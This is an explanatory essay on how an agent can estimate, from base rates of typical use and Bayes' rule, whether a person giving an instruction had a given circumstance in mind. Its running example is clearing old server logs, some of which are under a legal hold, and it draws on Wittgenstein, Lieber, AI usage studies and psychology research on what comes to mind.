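# Using typical use to estimate which circumstances an instruction-giver had in mind

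## What it means to have a circumstance in mind when giving an instruction

A person who gives an instruction has only some of the task's circumstances in mind. Whoever carries it out may find a fact that the instruction does not mention, and then has to judge whether the person who gave it had allowed for that fact. One way to judge is by typical use, meaning how people normally request and do that kind of task. The person probably allowed for a fact that turns up in nearly every such task, and probably did not allow for one that almost never does. Lawyers and philosophers of language have long worked on versions of this problem, which now also arises for AI systems that carry out requests with little supervision.

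Suppose someone asks an agent to free space on a server by clearing the old log files, which are records that programs keep of their activity. The agent opens the folder and finds that some of the old logs are under a hold, meaning the company's lawyers have told staff to preserve them for an investigation. The request doesn't mention the hold, so it's unclear whether the person who made it knew.

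A few terms make the question easier to handle.

- The requester is the person who gives the instruction.
- The agent is the person or AI system that carries it out.
- A circumstance is a fact about the situation that bears on how, or whether, to do the task. The hold is a circumstance; the colour of the server's casing is not.
- A pictured circumstance is one that the requester had in mind, or had already taken into account, when giving the instruction.
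- Silence means that the request does not mention the circumstance.

The agent can reread the request to see whether it mentions the hold, but it has to infer whether the requester had the hold in mind.

### Four cases

If the requester writes "clear the old logs, but leave the ones under the hold", they had the hold in mind and mentioned it, so the agent has nothing to infer.

The requester may also have had the hold in mind but not mentioned it. An administrator who got the lawyers' notice that morning may think nobody on the team needs to be told to leave held files alone. Another administrator who also knows about the hold may have watched the lawyers copy the held logs to an archive, and may want the server's copies removed with the rest. Both send the same request, so an agent who is certain that the requester had the hold in mind still doesn't know what to do with the held files.

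The purpose of a request can also cover circumstances the requester never thought of, in the sense that it clearly settles whether the request applies to them. Some of the old logs might be compressed files left behind by a long-retired program the requester has never heard of. They are old logs and they take up space, so the reason for the request applies to them too. The purpose can also rule something out. If the server's payment software still has one of the old logs open and would crash without it, the agent should know to keep that log without being told, because people free space on a server to keep it running.

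Finally, the requester may never have thought of the circumstance, and the purpose may not cover it. This is the hold again, with a requester who has not heard of it. Deleting the held logs would free space as well as deleting any others would, and nothing about freeing space tells the agent how much an investigation matters. The agent may feel sure that the requester would be appalled to see evidence destroyed. That confidence is probably justified, but it comes from what the agent knows about companies and courts. (What the agent ought to do about it is a further question.)

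### Wittgenstein's dice game

The definition of a pictured circumstance has two parts, "had in mind" and "had already taken into account". A simpler definition would keep only the first and count a circumstance as pictured if the requester thought of it while asking.

In a note beside section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) gives a reason to think that a speaker can have a circumstance in mind without consciously thinking of it. Someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. He leaves the question unanswered but clearly expects the answer to be no. The objection is fair even if the speaker wasn't thinking about dice at the time.

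Wittgenstein makes the same point with arithmetic. A teacher has a pupil continue a series by adding two, and beyond 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should follow 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this but warns against taking it to mean that the teacher thought of that step, since there were endlessly many others he did not think of. The teacher's claim means roughly that he would have replied "1002" if anyone had asked him then. Later in the book, Wittgenstein says more generally that a person can correctly say "I meant you to do this here" about a case they did not think of at all.

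So a person can have a circumstance in mind without consciously picturing it. Suppose an administrator agreed with her team two years ago that clean-ups skip anything under a hold, and she hasn't thought about holds since. When she asks an agent to delete the old logs, she has still taken holds into account, and the agent would be wrong to conclude that she overlooked them.

But the argument can be taken too far in the other direction. Suppose "pictured" covered every circumstance about which the requester would have given a clear answer if asked. A requester who has never heard of the hold would still say "certainly not" if asked whether an agent should delete logs under a hold. The hold would then count as pictured, as would the crash of the payment software, and there would be almost nothing a requester could miss.

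To judge whether a requester had a circumstance in mind, the useful question is how they would have responded to being told about it when they made the request, not what they would have wanted done about it. For example, they might have been told, "Some of these logs are under a hold." If they would have replied "I know, I've allowed for that", they had the hold in mind. If they would have replied "I had no idea", they did not, even if they would then have added "leave them alone, of course". Knowing about the hold is not quite the same as having it in mind, because a requester who would have said "Oh, I'd forgotten" knew about it but did not consider it when speaking.

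By this test, the speaker may or may not have had the dice game in mind, depending on a detail Wittgenstein does not give. A father with a settled rule against gambling at home had taken dice into account long before he spoke. A visitor who had never connected gambling with children had not, even though the purpose of the visitor's order excludes dice just as firmly. The note shows that a speaker can mean to exclude something without thinking of it, but not that the speaker had pictured everything they can be said to have meant.

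Asking the requester later may also fail to settle what they had in mind. Wittgenstein imagines a person in pain who hears a piano being tuned and says "It'll stop soon." Asked afterwards whether they had the pain or the piano-tuning in mind, the person says the piano-tuning. Wittgenstein asks whether the person is observing a connection that existed at the time or making one by answering, and suggests that one can say both. A requester who says, after the logs are gone, that of course they knew about the hold is in a similar position, so the agent should probably give that answer less weight than one given beforehand.

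### Lieber's soup meat

If the speaker's passing thoughts do not settle what an order includes, the person who receives it needs other evidence. Wittgenstein suggests looking at usual use. He says that how a formula is meant shows, for example, in the way we always use it and were taught to use it. More than a century earlier, the jurist Francis Lieber had worked through a household case of the same kind in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839).

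In an example from Lieber, a housekeeper hands a servant some money and says, "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things the servant has to understand. He should go as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the cuts the house commonly uses for soup, the best he can get at a fair price, from the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change, add nothing harmful to the meat, and fetch it for the family, not for himself. Lieber argues that the housekeeper could not have prevented all misunderstanding by spelling this out, because each of the eight specifications would have needed further specifications.

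Lieber presents all eight as the housekeeper's meaning, but she probably has only some of them in mind. She surely has the usual butcher in mind, in the broad sense, since she deals with him every week. It is hard to believe she has ever considered that the servant might put something injurious in the meat, though her purpose plainly covers that too. She states neither, and the servant gets both right without having to work out which one she thought of. For the cut and the butcher, Lieber points to the practice of this particular house, while the rule about change would hold in almost any house.

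In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, the legal scholar William Eskridge (1995) argues that the order seems simple because the housekeeper and the servant start from the same assumptions, and because those assumptions hold up as the servant carries out the task. In the log-file example, the second condition may fail. The requester and the agent may both have assumed that the folder held worthless old records, but that assumption may not hold now that the agent has looked inside.

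Lieber distinguishes interpretation, which is finding the sense the author intended to convey, from construction, which is drawing conclusions from the text about matters it does not directly express. Reasoning about what an author did not foresee is construction. In his example, Thomas Cumming, a bachelor who had made a fortune in the United States, left a large sum in his will to his nephew in England, also called Thomas Cumming. The nephew was already dead when his uncle made the will, and had left an only child with the same name. The uncle never learned of the death or the birth. Lieber concedes that the uncle cannot have meant the child, but holds that the child should get the money because the will shows a wish to benefit the English branch of the family.

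This is consistent with Wittgenstein's view that one can mean a case without thinking of it. The arithmetic teacher already knew enough to answer "1002" but had not been asked, whereas the uncle would have had to learn something first. The same difference separates a speaker who replies "I know, I've allowed for that" from one who replies "I had no idea."

William Hammond, who edited Lieber's book in 1880, added a Pennsylvania case from 1873 with the opposite result. Two congregations, one Reformed and one Lutheran, had built a church together for "divine service". The Lutherans later opened a Sunday school in it, and the Reformed congregation sued. The court sided with the Reformed congregation, partly because nobody in the neighbourhood had thought of Sunday schools when the two made their agreement. The court therefore excluded an unforeseen use, whereas the Cumming will gives the money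 to an unforeseen person. The two cases show that knowing someone did not picture a circumstance doesn't settle how to treat it.

None of these boundaries is sharp. In *Interpretation and Construction 1*, a history of the distinction as contract lawyers use it, Klass (2015) finds Lieber's account not entirely satisfactory, and Lieber himself allowed that interpretation and construction can come very close together. He also observed that speakers asked about a series of connected cases usually become unsure how far their own words were supposed to reach. Similarly, Wittgenstein remarks that it is not always clear what to call the "point" of an order. Someone who wants old logs gone may want space, a lower storage bill, or an end to the warning messages, and the instruction may cover a given circumstance under one of these purposes but not another.

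### Four questions about one request

An agent who finds the held logs could be asking any of four things.

| Question | In the log-file example |
| --- | --- |
| What did they picture? | The requester had, or had not, allowed for the hold when asking. |
| What do they want? | The requester would like the held logs kept, whether or not they had heard of the hold. |
| What do the words mean? | "Old log files" takes in every log past a certain age, held ones included. |
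| Has the agent met this before? | The agent has never seen a hold; the requester deals with one every month. |

The first two differed in the case of the two administrators, who both knew of the hold but wanted opposite things done about it. Lieber uses a schoolroom example to distinguish what words mean from what a speaker means. A teacher tells a pupil that his sentence doesn't mean what he meant to say. The teacher is right to go by the general rules of the language, because the lesson is about using words correctly. But when a speaker simply wants to convey something, Lieber holds that the true sense is whatever they intended, even if they used the wrong words.

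Whether the words of an instruction fit a thing is also a poor guide to whether anyone pictured it. Old statutes used the word "highway" before there were railways, and Lieber asks whether railways are highways. Hammond notes that a North Carolina court held that they were not highways for the purposes of a law on highway robbery, though for most other purposes they no doubt were. The legislators had not pictured railways in either case. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected more generally to H. L. A. Hart's theory of statutes, which relied on the "standard instances" of individual words. Fuller argued that readers of a statute look for the objective of the whole provision.

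The agent's own experience is the easiest of the four to mistake for the requester's. The requester may be used to a hold that surprises the agent, or may never have heard of holds even if the agent has handled hundreds. The agent's experience is evidence about the requester only to the extent that it is typical of people who make such requests.

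## How base rates yield an estimate of what the requester pictured

A base rate is how often something occurs among cases of a given kind. When an agent is asked to clear out logs and finds some under a hold, the relevant base rate is how often people who make that request in that situation have the hold in mind. This rate gives the typical-use prior, which is the probability that a requester pictured a circumstance, based on how people normally request and do that kind of task, before the agent uses any evidence about this requester. Published figures rarely measure it. They mostly count how often things happen or how often people ask for them, and inferring what people have in mind from those counts requires a further assumption.

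### Three frequencies

For any circumstance, an agent could be estimating one of three rates:

- how often it arises when people do the task, whether or not anyone asked them to
- how often it arises when one person asks another to do the task
- how often requesters have it in mind, among the requests where it is present.

Only the last of these is the typical-use prior.

Watering houseplants shows how much the rates can differ. Owners are seldom away when someone waters their plants, because they do most of the watering themselves. But when an owner asks a neighbour to do it, the owner is usually away. A neighbour who judged by watering in general would think the owner's absence unusual.

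A circumstance can also be common in requests without being on anyone's mind. In a town with hard tap water, the neighbour will use hard water every time, and most owners have probably never considered what it does to the soil. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter, by contrast, have often thought about a house fire, and may have written down what to do, although very few babysitters ever face one.

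How often a circumstance arises is only indirect evidence of how often people have it in mind. The inference assumes that people more often think of what they more often encounter, which is plausible but needs support from psychology. In the log-file example, the reasoning is that few clean-ups involve a hold, so most people who ask for clean-ups have seldom dealt with one, and therefore few of them have a hold in mind when they ask.

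Base rates are a weaker guide when a rare circumstance comes with a warning. Lawyers who impose a legal hold usually tell the staff who look after the files, so an administrator whose server has a hold is more likely to be thinking about holds than one whose server has none. The typical-use prior therefore counts only requests where the circumstance is present.

### Bayes' rule for a silent request

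The agent knows something else, which is that the request did not mention the hold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines that silence with the typical-use prior. Let K stand for "the requester had the circumstance in mind", c for the presence of the circumstance, and s for silence. A vertical bar means "given that". Then:

P(K | c, s) = P(K | c) P(s | K, c) / [P(K | c) P(s | K, c) + P(not K | c) P(s | not K, c)]

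- P(K | c) is the typical-use prior.
- P(s | K, c) is the chance that a requester who has the circumstance in mind leaves it out of the request. They may think it too obvious to mention, or be in a hurry.
- P(not K | c) is the chance that the requester does not have it in mind, which is 1 minus the prior.
- P(s | not K, c) is the chance of silence from a requester who does not have it in mind. It is close to 1, since people can hardly mention what they have not thought of. (An exception is a company form with a line about holds that the requester pastes in without reading.)
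- P(K | c, s) is what the agent wants to know: the chance that this requester, who said nothing, had the circumstance in mind all the same.

The numerator covers silent requesters who had the circumstance in mind, and the denominator covers all silent requesters, so the result is the share of them who had it in mind.

If people never mention a circumstance they haven't thought of, a requester's silence about it either lowers the probability that they had it in mind or leaves the prior unchanged. The prior is unchanged when even people who had the circumstance in mind wouldn't mention it. The more reliably such people do mention it, the more silence lowers the probability.

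### The log-file example in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose a hold applies in 3% of requests to clear old logs. When there is a hold, 20% of requesters have it in mind, and 90% of those would mention it. Nobody mentions a hold they don't have in mind.

Out of 10,000 requests, 300 involve a hold. In 60 of those, the requester has the hold in mind, and 54 of the 60 mention it. The other 6 don't mention it, and neither do the 240 requesters who don't have the hold in mind. The agent in the example has received one of these 246 requests. Only 6 of them, or about 2.4%, came from someone who had the hold in mind.

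The formula gives the same answer. The numerator is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, the denominator is 0.02 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.82, and 0.02/0.82 is about 2.4%. The agent should lower its estimate of the chance from one in five before reading the request to about one in forty after finding no mention of the hold.

This is only the chance that the requester had taken the hold into account, not the chance that they want the held logs deleted. The 6 could include both administrators from earlier, who knew of the hold but wanted opposite things.

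The result depends heavily on the 90% figure. If only half of the requesters who had the hold in mind would mention it, the numerator becomes 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and the denominator becomes 0.90, so the chance rises to about 11%. If only one in ten would mention it, the chance is about 18%, only slightly below the 20% the agent started with.

The 90% figure may be too high. The administrator who agreed with her team two years ago that clean-ups skip held files has the hold in mind, but she would probably not mention it when asking for a clean-up. Suppose half of the requesters who have the hold in mind are like her, and 10% of them would mention it, while the other half heard from the lawyers this week, and 90% of them would mention it. Overall, 50% would mention it, and the chance that a requester who doesn't mention the hold has it in mind is 11%, over four times the original result.

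The prior can be less precise when people nearly always mention what they have in mind. If 90% of requesters who have a hold in mind mention it, even a prior of 50% leaves only about a 9% chance that a silent requester has one in mind. An agent who is sure that people would mention a hold can therefore be quite unsure how many have one in mind and still conclude that a silent requester probably does not.

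### What the 3% is for

The 3% frequency of holds doesn't affect the result; it only determines how many requests have no hold and are set aside, here 9,700. If 30% of requests had a hold, there would be 3,000 of them. The requester would have the hold in mind in 600 and not mention it in 60 of those. In the other 2,400, the requester would not have it in mind and so would not mention it either. The share of unmentioned holds that the requester had in mind would be 60 out of 2,460, again 2.4%. The frequency of holds cancels out because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula.

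Once the agent has found the hold, the estimated chance that the requester had it in mind is 20%, however rare holds are. Multiplying that by 3% gives 0.6%, which is the share of all clean-up requests in which a hold exists and the requester has it in mind, but the agent already knows that this request involves a hold. The 3% would have been useful earlier, for deciding whether to check for holds before deleting anything.

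The 3% still matters indirectly, because it is part of the reason for setting the prior as low as 20%. At a firm in constant litigation, 60% of clean-up requests might involve a hold. Its administrators would deal with holds every week, so perhaps 80% of them would have the hold in mind. If 90% of those would still mention it, the chance that an administrator who doesn't mention the hold has it in mind is 0.08/0.28, or about 29%.

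But people at that firm would probably also mention holds less often, because everyone there knows to leave held files alone. If only 10% of those with the hold in mind would mention it, the chance that a silent requester had it in mind is 0.72/0.92, or about 78%. This table gives that chance under both priors.

| Share who would mention the hold if they had it in mind | If 20% have it in mind | If 80% have it in mind |
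| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 78% |

The ordinary company is near the top left of the table and the litigious firm is near the bottom right. When a circumstance is common, more requesters have it in mind and a smaller share of them mention it. Both changes make it more likely that a requester who didn't mention the circumstance had allowed for it. This is why Lieber's servant can be confident about the usual butcher even though the housekeeper never names him.

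### A similar formula in BASIS

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, give a formula for a wider version of the problem. BASIS is a set of test cases for AI agents in which the user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one of them, a user runs a Python program and gets an error message saying that it cannot find a package. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. In fact the package is already there, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling won't help. The agent needs to work out what the user believes, and Ruan and colleagues describe that inference as:

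P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) P(b | o, g)

Here b is the user's belief, o is what the user has observed (the error message), g is the request, and τ is the history of the interaction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula leaves out the denominator, which only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each belief is given what the user saw and asked for. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how well each belief explains the history.

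The formula for K allows only two answers, either that the requester overlooked the hold or that they allowed for it as it actually stands. A requester who knows about the hold but thinks it ended last month fits neither. Because b can be any belief, an agent can use it to treat "the hold has ended" as a separate possibility.

The log-file calculation treats the requester's silence as evidence that changes the prior, while BASIS includes the request in the prior and treats the history as the new evidence. An agent could use the two formulas in sequence, starting from the 2.4% and then adding the history. Suppose the requester had earlier asked which lawyer was handling the investigation, and suppose people who have the hold in mind are ten times as likely to ask that as people who do not. Among silent requesters the odds were 6 to 240, or 1 to 40, so multiplying by ten gives odds of 1 to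 4, or a 20% chance that the requester had the hold in mind.

The BASIS formula also assumes that the agent knows what the user has observed. This is reasonable when the user pastes in an error message, but an agent clearing a server may not know whether the user ever opened a particular folder. Ruan and colleagues offer the formula as a conceptual description and do not put numbers into it, so anyone using it still has to find a prior.

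### What usage studies count

AI developers publish studies of what people ask their systems to do, and these look like a natural source of base rates. One of the latest is Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which came out on 5 November and covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI model. The study is useful here because Anthropic compared what researchers ask Claude to do with how they spend their working time. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives these figures:

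| Research task | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Researchers spend slightly more time collecting data than analysing it, but they bring analysis to Claude about three times as often as collection. The share for data analysis is even higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 48.1%. An estimate of what researchers ask for based on how they spend their time would therefore put the two tasks in the wrong order.

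The comparison is rough, because one column measures hours and the other counts sessions. A month of fieldwork might produce a single request, while an afternoon of analysis might produce ten. The figures support a general claim about which kinds of research task people bring to Claude. But according to IT之家, Anthropic kept only labels for the field, subfield and task of each session, to protect privacy. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a particular circumstance arises within a task, such as duplicate records in a dataset, or whether the researcher knew about it.

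Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to the log-file example. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In 17% of them the main activity was operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring systems, and presumably clearing old logs. So requests of this general type are common, but the study doesn't report how many servers had a hold.

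In the same study, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A person who leaves the choice of files to the agent may well not have looked at them. This seems to be a reason to lower the prior that the requester had in mind circumstances that only show up in the folder. It is a weak reason, though, because people can leave a decision to someone else and still know what it involves. The administrator with the two-year-old rule also leaves the choice of files to the agent.

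Base rates from usage studies also go out of date. Over the seven months of the coding study, the share of sessions spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. New users and better models may each explain part of the change. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of use in February 2026 than in November 2025.

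Some usage patterns change much faster. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A company's holds presumably also come in bursts after lawsuits and investigations, so a yearly average would be too low for the month after a lawsuit and too high for most other months.

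Users of an AI system also differ from the general population. In the survey that accompanies the June edition, about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs. That is roughly those jobs' share of Claude use, but they make up only 4% of US employment. The difference matters a good deal if someone uses the figures to estimate what an ordinary office manager would have in mind, and less if the agent only wants to know about people who use Claude.

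Anthropic says in the same report that "usage data only carries so much information", so it began surveying users directly. The survey asked about their work and what they expect from AI. It did not ask whether they had thought of a particular circumstance when making a request, though a survey could.

### Which jobs people hand over

A circumstance can be more or less common in requests than in the task as a whole, because people choose which work to hand over. Statisticians call this a selection effect. For example, an administrator may have a program that clears old logs every night and turn to an agent only when something about a server is unusual.

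Suppose a company clears logs 1,000 times a year. The nightly program does 900 of these clean-ups, and administrators ask an agent to do the other 100. Three clean-ups in each group involve a hold, so holds arise in 0.6% of all clean-ups but in 3% of the requests. An agent that relied on the company's overall records would underestimate by a factor of five how often requests involve holds.

Anthropic's study of scientists might seem to count against using typical use to estimate what a requester pictured. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which summarizes the findings, reports that researchers turn to Claude mainly for work it is already good at rather than for what they consider their hardest problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that sessions cluster around data analysis, although the scientists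 surveyed ranked forming ideas and gathering data as more important to research results.

But a hard problem is not necessarily an unusual case. Data analysis may be a routine kind of task that Claude does well, yet a researcher may use Claude only for the occasional dataset that the usual script can't read. Sorting sessions by kind of task would not reveal this. The coding study also leaves out non-interactive use, where no person is exchanging messages with the agent, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Nightly clean-ups would be among the excluded sessions.

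Results also vary with whose requests the researchers count. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, whereas Anthropic had found data analysis slightly more common than writing. The two studies differ in their users, categories and unit of counting, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but an agent has no single figure to look up for what scientists normally ask for.

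Selection also affects the typical-use prior in ways that the frequency of holds doesn't show. If the administrators behind the 3 requests that involved a hold made them because the nightly program had stopped at the held files, all 3 had the hold in mind and would probably have mentioned it. If they made them because the servers had just come over from another team, perhaps none of them had heard of the hold. Holds arise in 3% of requests either way, but the prior that the requester had the hold in mind is 100% in the first case and close to zero in the second. An agent choosing a prior therefore needs to know why people hand over this kind of job as well as how often.

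### What people write down

Ordinary text, such as forum posts about deleted logs, guides to managing servers, and court rulings about destroyed evidence, describes circumstances in far more detail than a usage study does. An agent could try to estimate how common something is from how often people write about it, but this goes wrong because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013).

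"Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" uses phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 to show that how often people write about an event can differ greatly from how often it happens. "Murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". The clearest comparison uses US travel figures for 2006, when motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million. Yet the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

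Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Listeners assume a man has two legs, so people don't usually mention it. The other cause is that people write about what they expect readers to care about. Rarity alone is not enough, since a scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy but is usually too trivial to report.

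Web text about legal holds and deleted logs would probably be misleading in the same way. A company that destroys evidence may end up in a court ruling and several news stories, while a smooth clean-up gives nobody a reason to write about it. An agent that relied on this text would overestimate how often clean-ups involve legal holds. The type of text also matters, as Gordon and Van Durme note of newspapers and encyclopedias. A law firm's blog will have more about holds than an administrators' forum.

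This distortion could sometimes be useful, though, to an agent that wants to know what people have in mind. In the same web text, phrases such as "my eyes" appear about 18 million times and those such as "my spleen" about 47,000 times. Nearly everyone has both, so the counts don't reflect how many people have each organ, but they may be a fair guide to which organ people think about.

Phrase counts don't show what people take for granted. "Was on time" is a rare phrase, yet someone who turns up for a train has certainly considered the need to be punctual. People may not mention a circumstance because they never think of it, like the spleen, or because they assume everyone knows it, like a man's two legs. An agent faces the same ambiguity when a request doesn't mention a circumstance, and counting phrases in more text does not remove it.

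Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking at what sentences take for granted instead of what they assert. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. The method could suit this problem well. An administrator who writes "I cleared the old logs and forgot to check for holds" treats the check as a normal part of the job. A large number of such sentences would be evidence that administrators think about holds, however rarely they meet one. Gordon and Van Durme do not claim that this solves the problem, and they point out that people still refer far more often to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed". (Language models also learn largely from text, so their sense of what is typical may have the same bias.)

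### What people say during a session

Logs of coding sessions contain the user's requests, the circumstances the agent found and the user's reactions. Two recent studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of such logs, to measure how much users leave out. Ruan and colleagues estimate that about 47% of user instructions in SWE-chat are incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions and found that 56% of first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. They also judged that an agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

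The two figures are close but not independent, since four researchers worked on both papers. With only 100 sessions, the 56% could also easily be off by ten points.

Both figures count what users left out, whether or not they had it in mind, so neither is a typical-use prior. In the log-file example, all 246 requests that don't mention the hold would count as omissions, including the 6 from people who had allowed for it. Ruan and colleagues also list personal preferences among the causes of the gaps they found, and a user can know their own preference without stating it.

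The 52% also needs care because the user may not have known what an agent could learn from the project. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user whose online checkout keeps timing out, and who asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The user does not know that a payment that times out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so retrying it would charge the customer twice. An agent could learn this from the request logs.

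Session logs could still give a better estimate than the other sources if researchers used them differently. Sometimes an agent tells the user about a circumstance before acting on it, and the user replies that they had allowed for it or had no idea. Researchers could collect these exchanges for one kind of circumstance and count the answers. Anthropic already does something similar on a large scale. To rate a user's expertise, it has a model read the session and note, among other things, whether the user tends to correct Claude or the reverse.

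Such a count would have its own biases. Agents probably raise a circumstance more often when they suspect that the user has missed it, which would make users look less aware than they are. Users who don't want to seem careless may say they knew, which would make them look more aware. Anthropic warns that public datasets of AI use lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI, so a prior from a hobbyist's projects might not suit a company's servers. A fairly simple remedy for the first bias is to have the agent mention randomly chosen circumstances, including ones it assumes the user already knows about.

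## Whether people picture the typical case

To infer what a requester had in mind from how often a circumstance arises, an agent relies on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. What comes to mind when people think of a task follows how often its circumstances occur.
2. The frequencies the agent knows resemble the requester's own experience.
3. So the requester probably pictured the frequent circumstances and probably did not picture the rare ones.

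The argument could fail if people don't think mainly of what is frequent, or if their experience is quite different from what the agent's records show. Psychologists have tested fairly directly whether people think mainly of frequent cases, but the participants were answering questionnaires, not giving instructions.

### The first number that comes to mind

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked about 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One hundred online participants judged either the average or the ideal amount, each for 20 of the quantities. Another 100 typed the first number that came to mind, within five seconds if they could.

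For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number that came to mind fell between people's estimate of the average and their ideal, about twice as many as chance would give. For television, the first number was 2.9 hours, the estimated average was 3.4 and the ideal was 1.6. If only frequency mattered, the first numbers should have centred on the estimated average. In a regression on the logarithms of the figures, the coefficient was 0.77 for the average and 0.18 for the ideal. So premise 1 is largely right, but something besides frequency also affects what people think of.

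Many of the 40 quantities are habits that people choose, like exercise or coffee. For an agent that has run into a problem, the more useful ones are things that go wrong:

| Quantity | Judged average | Judged ideal | First to mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer crashes in a week | 3.07 | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| Minutes waiting on the phone for customer service | 20.21 | 3.88 | 13.29 |
| Parking tickets in a year | 1.67 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
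| Minutes late for an appointment | 14.22 | 3.04 | 13.60 |
| Middle-school pupils bullied | 17.59% | 0.81% | 19.46% |

For crashes, the first number is about two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. For lateness it is almost the same as the average, and for bullying it is on the opposite side of the average from the ideal.

The crash figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "average" is only what participants guessed. In *Folk Judgments of Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2015) asked an earlier group a similar question. That group guessed 4.78 crashes a month, or about 1.1 a week, which is almost exactly the number that came first to mind in 2018. The later group may have guessed the average too high. The pattern across all 40 quantities is better evidence than any one of them.

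### Why common failures may drop out

To see how frequency and goodness combine, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing", so that they controlled everything participants knew about it. Each of 400 participants saw, one person at a time, how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade from A+ to D- for each amount. Half learned that flubbing was healthy and more was better, and the other half that anything beyond a few minutes was dangerous.

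Participants then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. It averaged 60 when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was unhealthy, although both groups had seen the same amounts. Their estimates of the average were closer together, at 49 and 41. In a follow-up with 101 people, Bear and colleagues gave some participants labels about the altitude at which people flubbed instead of about health. The altitude labels did not noticeably shift the first number away from the estimated average, so the effect seems to depend on goodness rather than on just any extra information.

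The formula that best fitted the answers multiplies the two influences:

chance that x comes to mind ∝ Stat(x) × Ideal(x) + C

Stat(x) is how common the amount x is, Ideal(x) is how good it is, and C is a small constant that allows for stray answers. A formula that added the two influences fitted clearly worse.

The difference matters for failures. If frequency and goodness added up, a very common problem would come to mind however unwelcome it was. When they multiply, a low goodness rating can cancel most of the effect of frequency. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of log clean-ups go smoothly and 30% run into a file that some program still has open. If people rate the smooth case 1 for goodness and the open-file case 0.25, the products are 0.7 and 0.075. The open-file case then makes up about 10% of what comes to mind, a third of its real frequency.

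A requester may therefore picture the task going better than it does on average, and may not picture a common failure.

These results apply only partly to people giving instructions. Participants had to name a single number, whereas someone who asks for a clean-up can think of several circumstances at once. The experiments also measure only passing thoughts, so they miss standing arrangements like the team's old agreement to skip held files. They probably understate how prepared requesters are for failures.

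### Good examples and typical ones

*The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) reports similar experiments with 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults. The researchers described a fictional tool and said whether longer or shorter ones were better. Participants then either gave the first example that came to mind or predicted what a randomly chosen one would be like. Adults leaned towards the better tool in their first examples but not in their predictions. Children aged six to nine leaned towards it in both.

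So adults can apparently keep track of how things usually are while thinking first of something better. This helps explain a finding that seems to count against Bear and colleagues. Kim and Murphy (2011), in *Ideals and Category Typicality*, found that adults treat average examples of a category, not ideal ones, as representative. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, report that ideals do influence which examples people call typical, so the evidence on typicality is mixed. But even if Kim and Murphy are right, choosing a representative example is more like predicting a random one than saying what comes to mind. An administrator could accurately describe the typical clean-up, including the open files, and still have been thinking of a smoother one when she made the request.

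An agent's developer who wanted to survey administrators would therefore have to be careful about asking what is "normal", because the answers would also reflect what they consider ideal. In the 2015 study, one group put the average at 4.78 crashes a month, while a different group put the normal number at 1.60.

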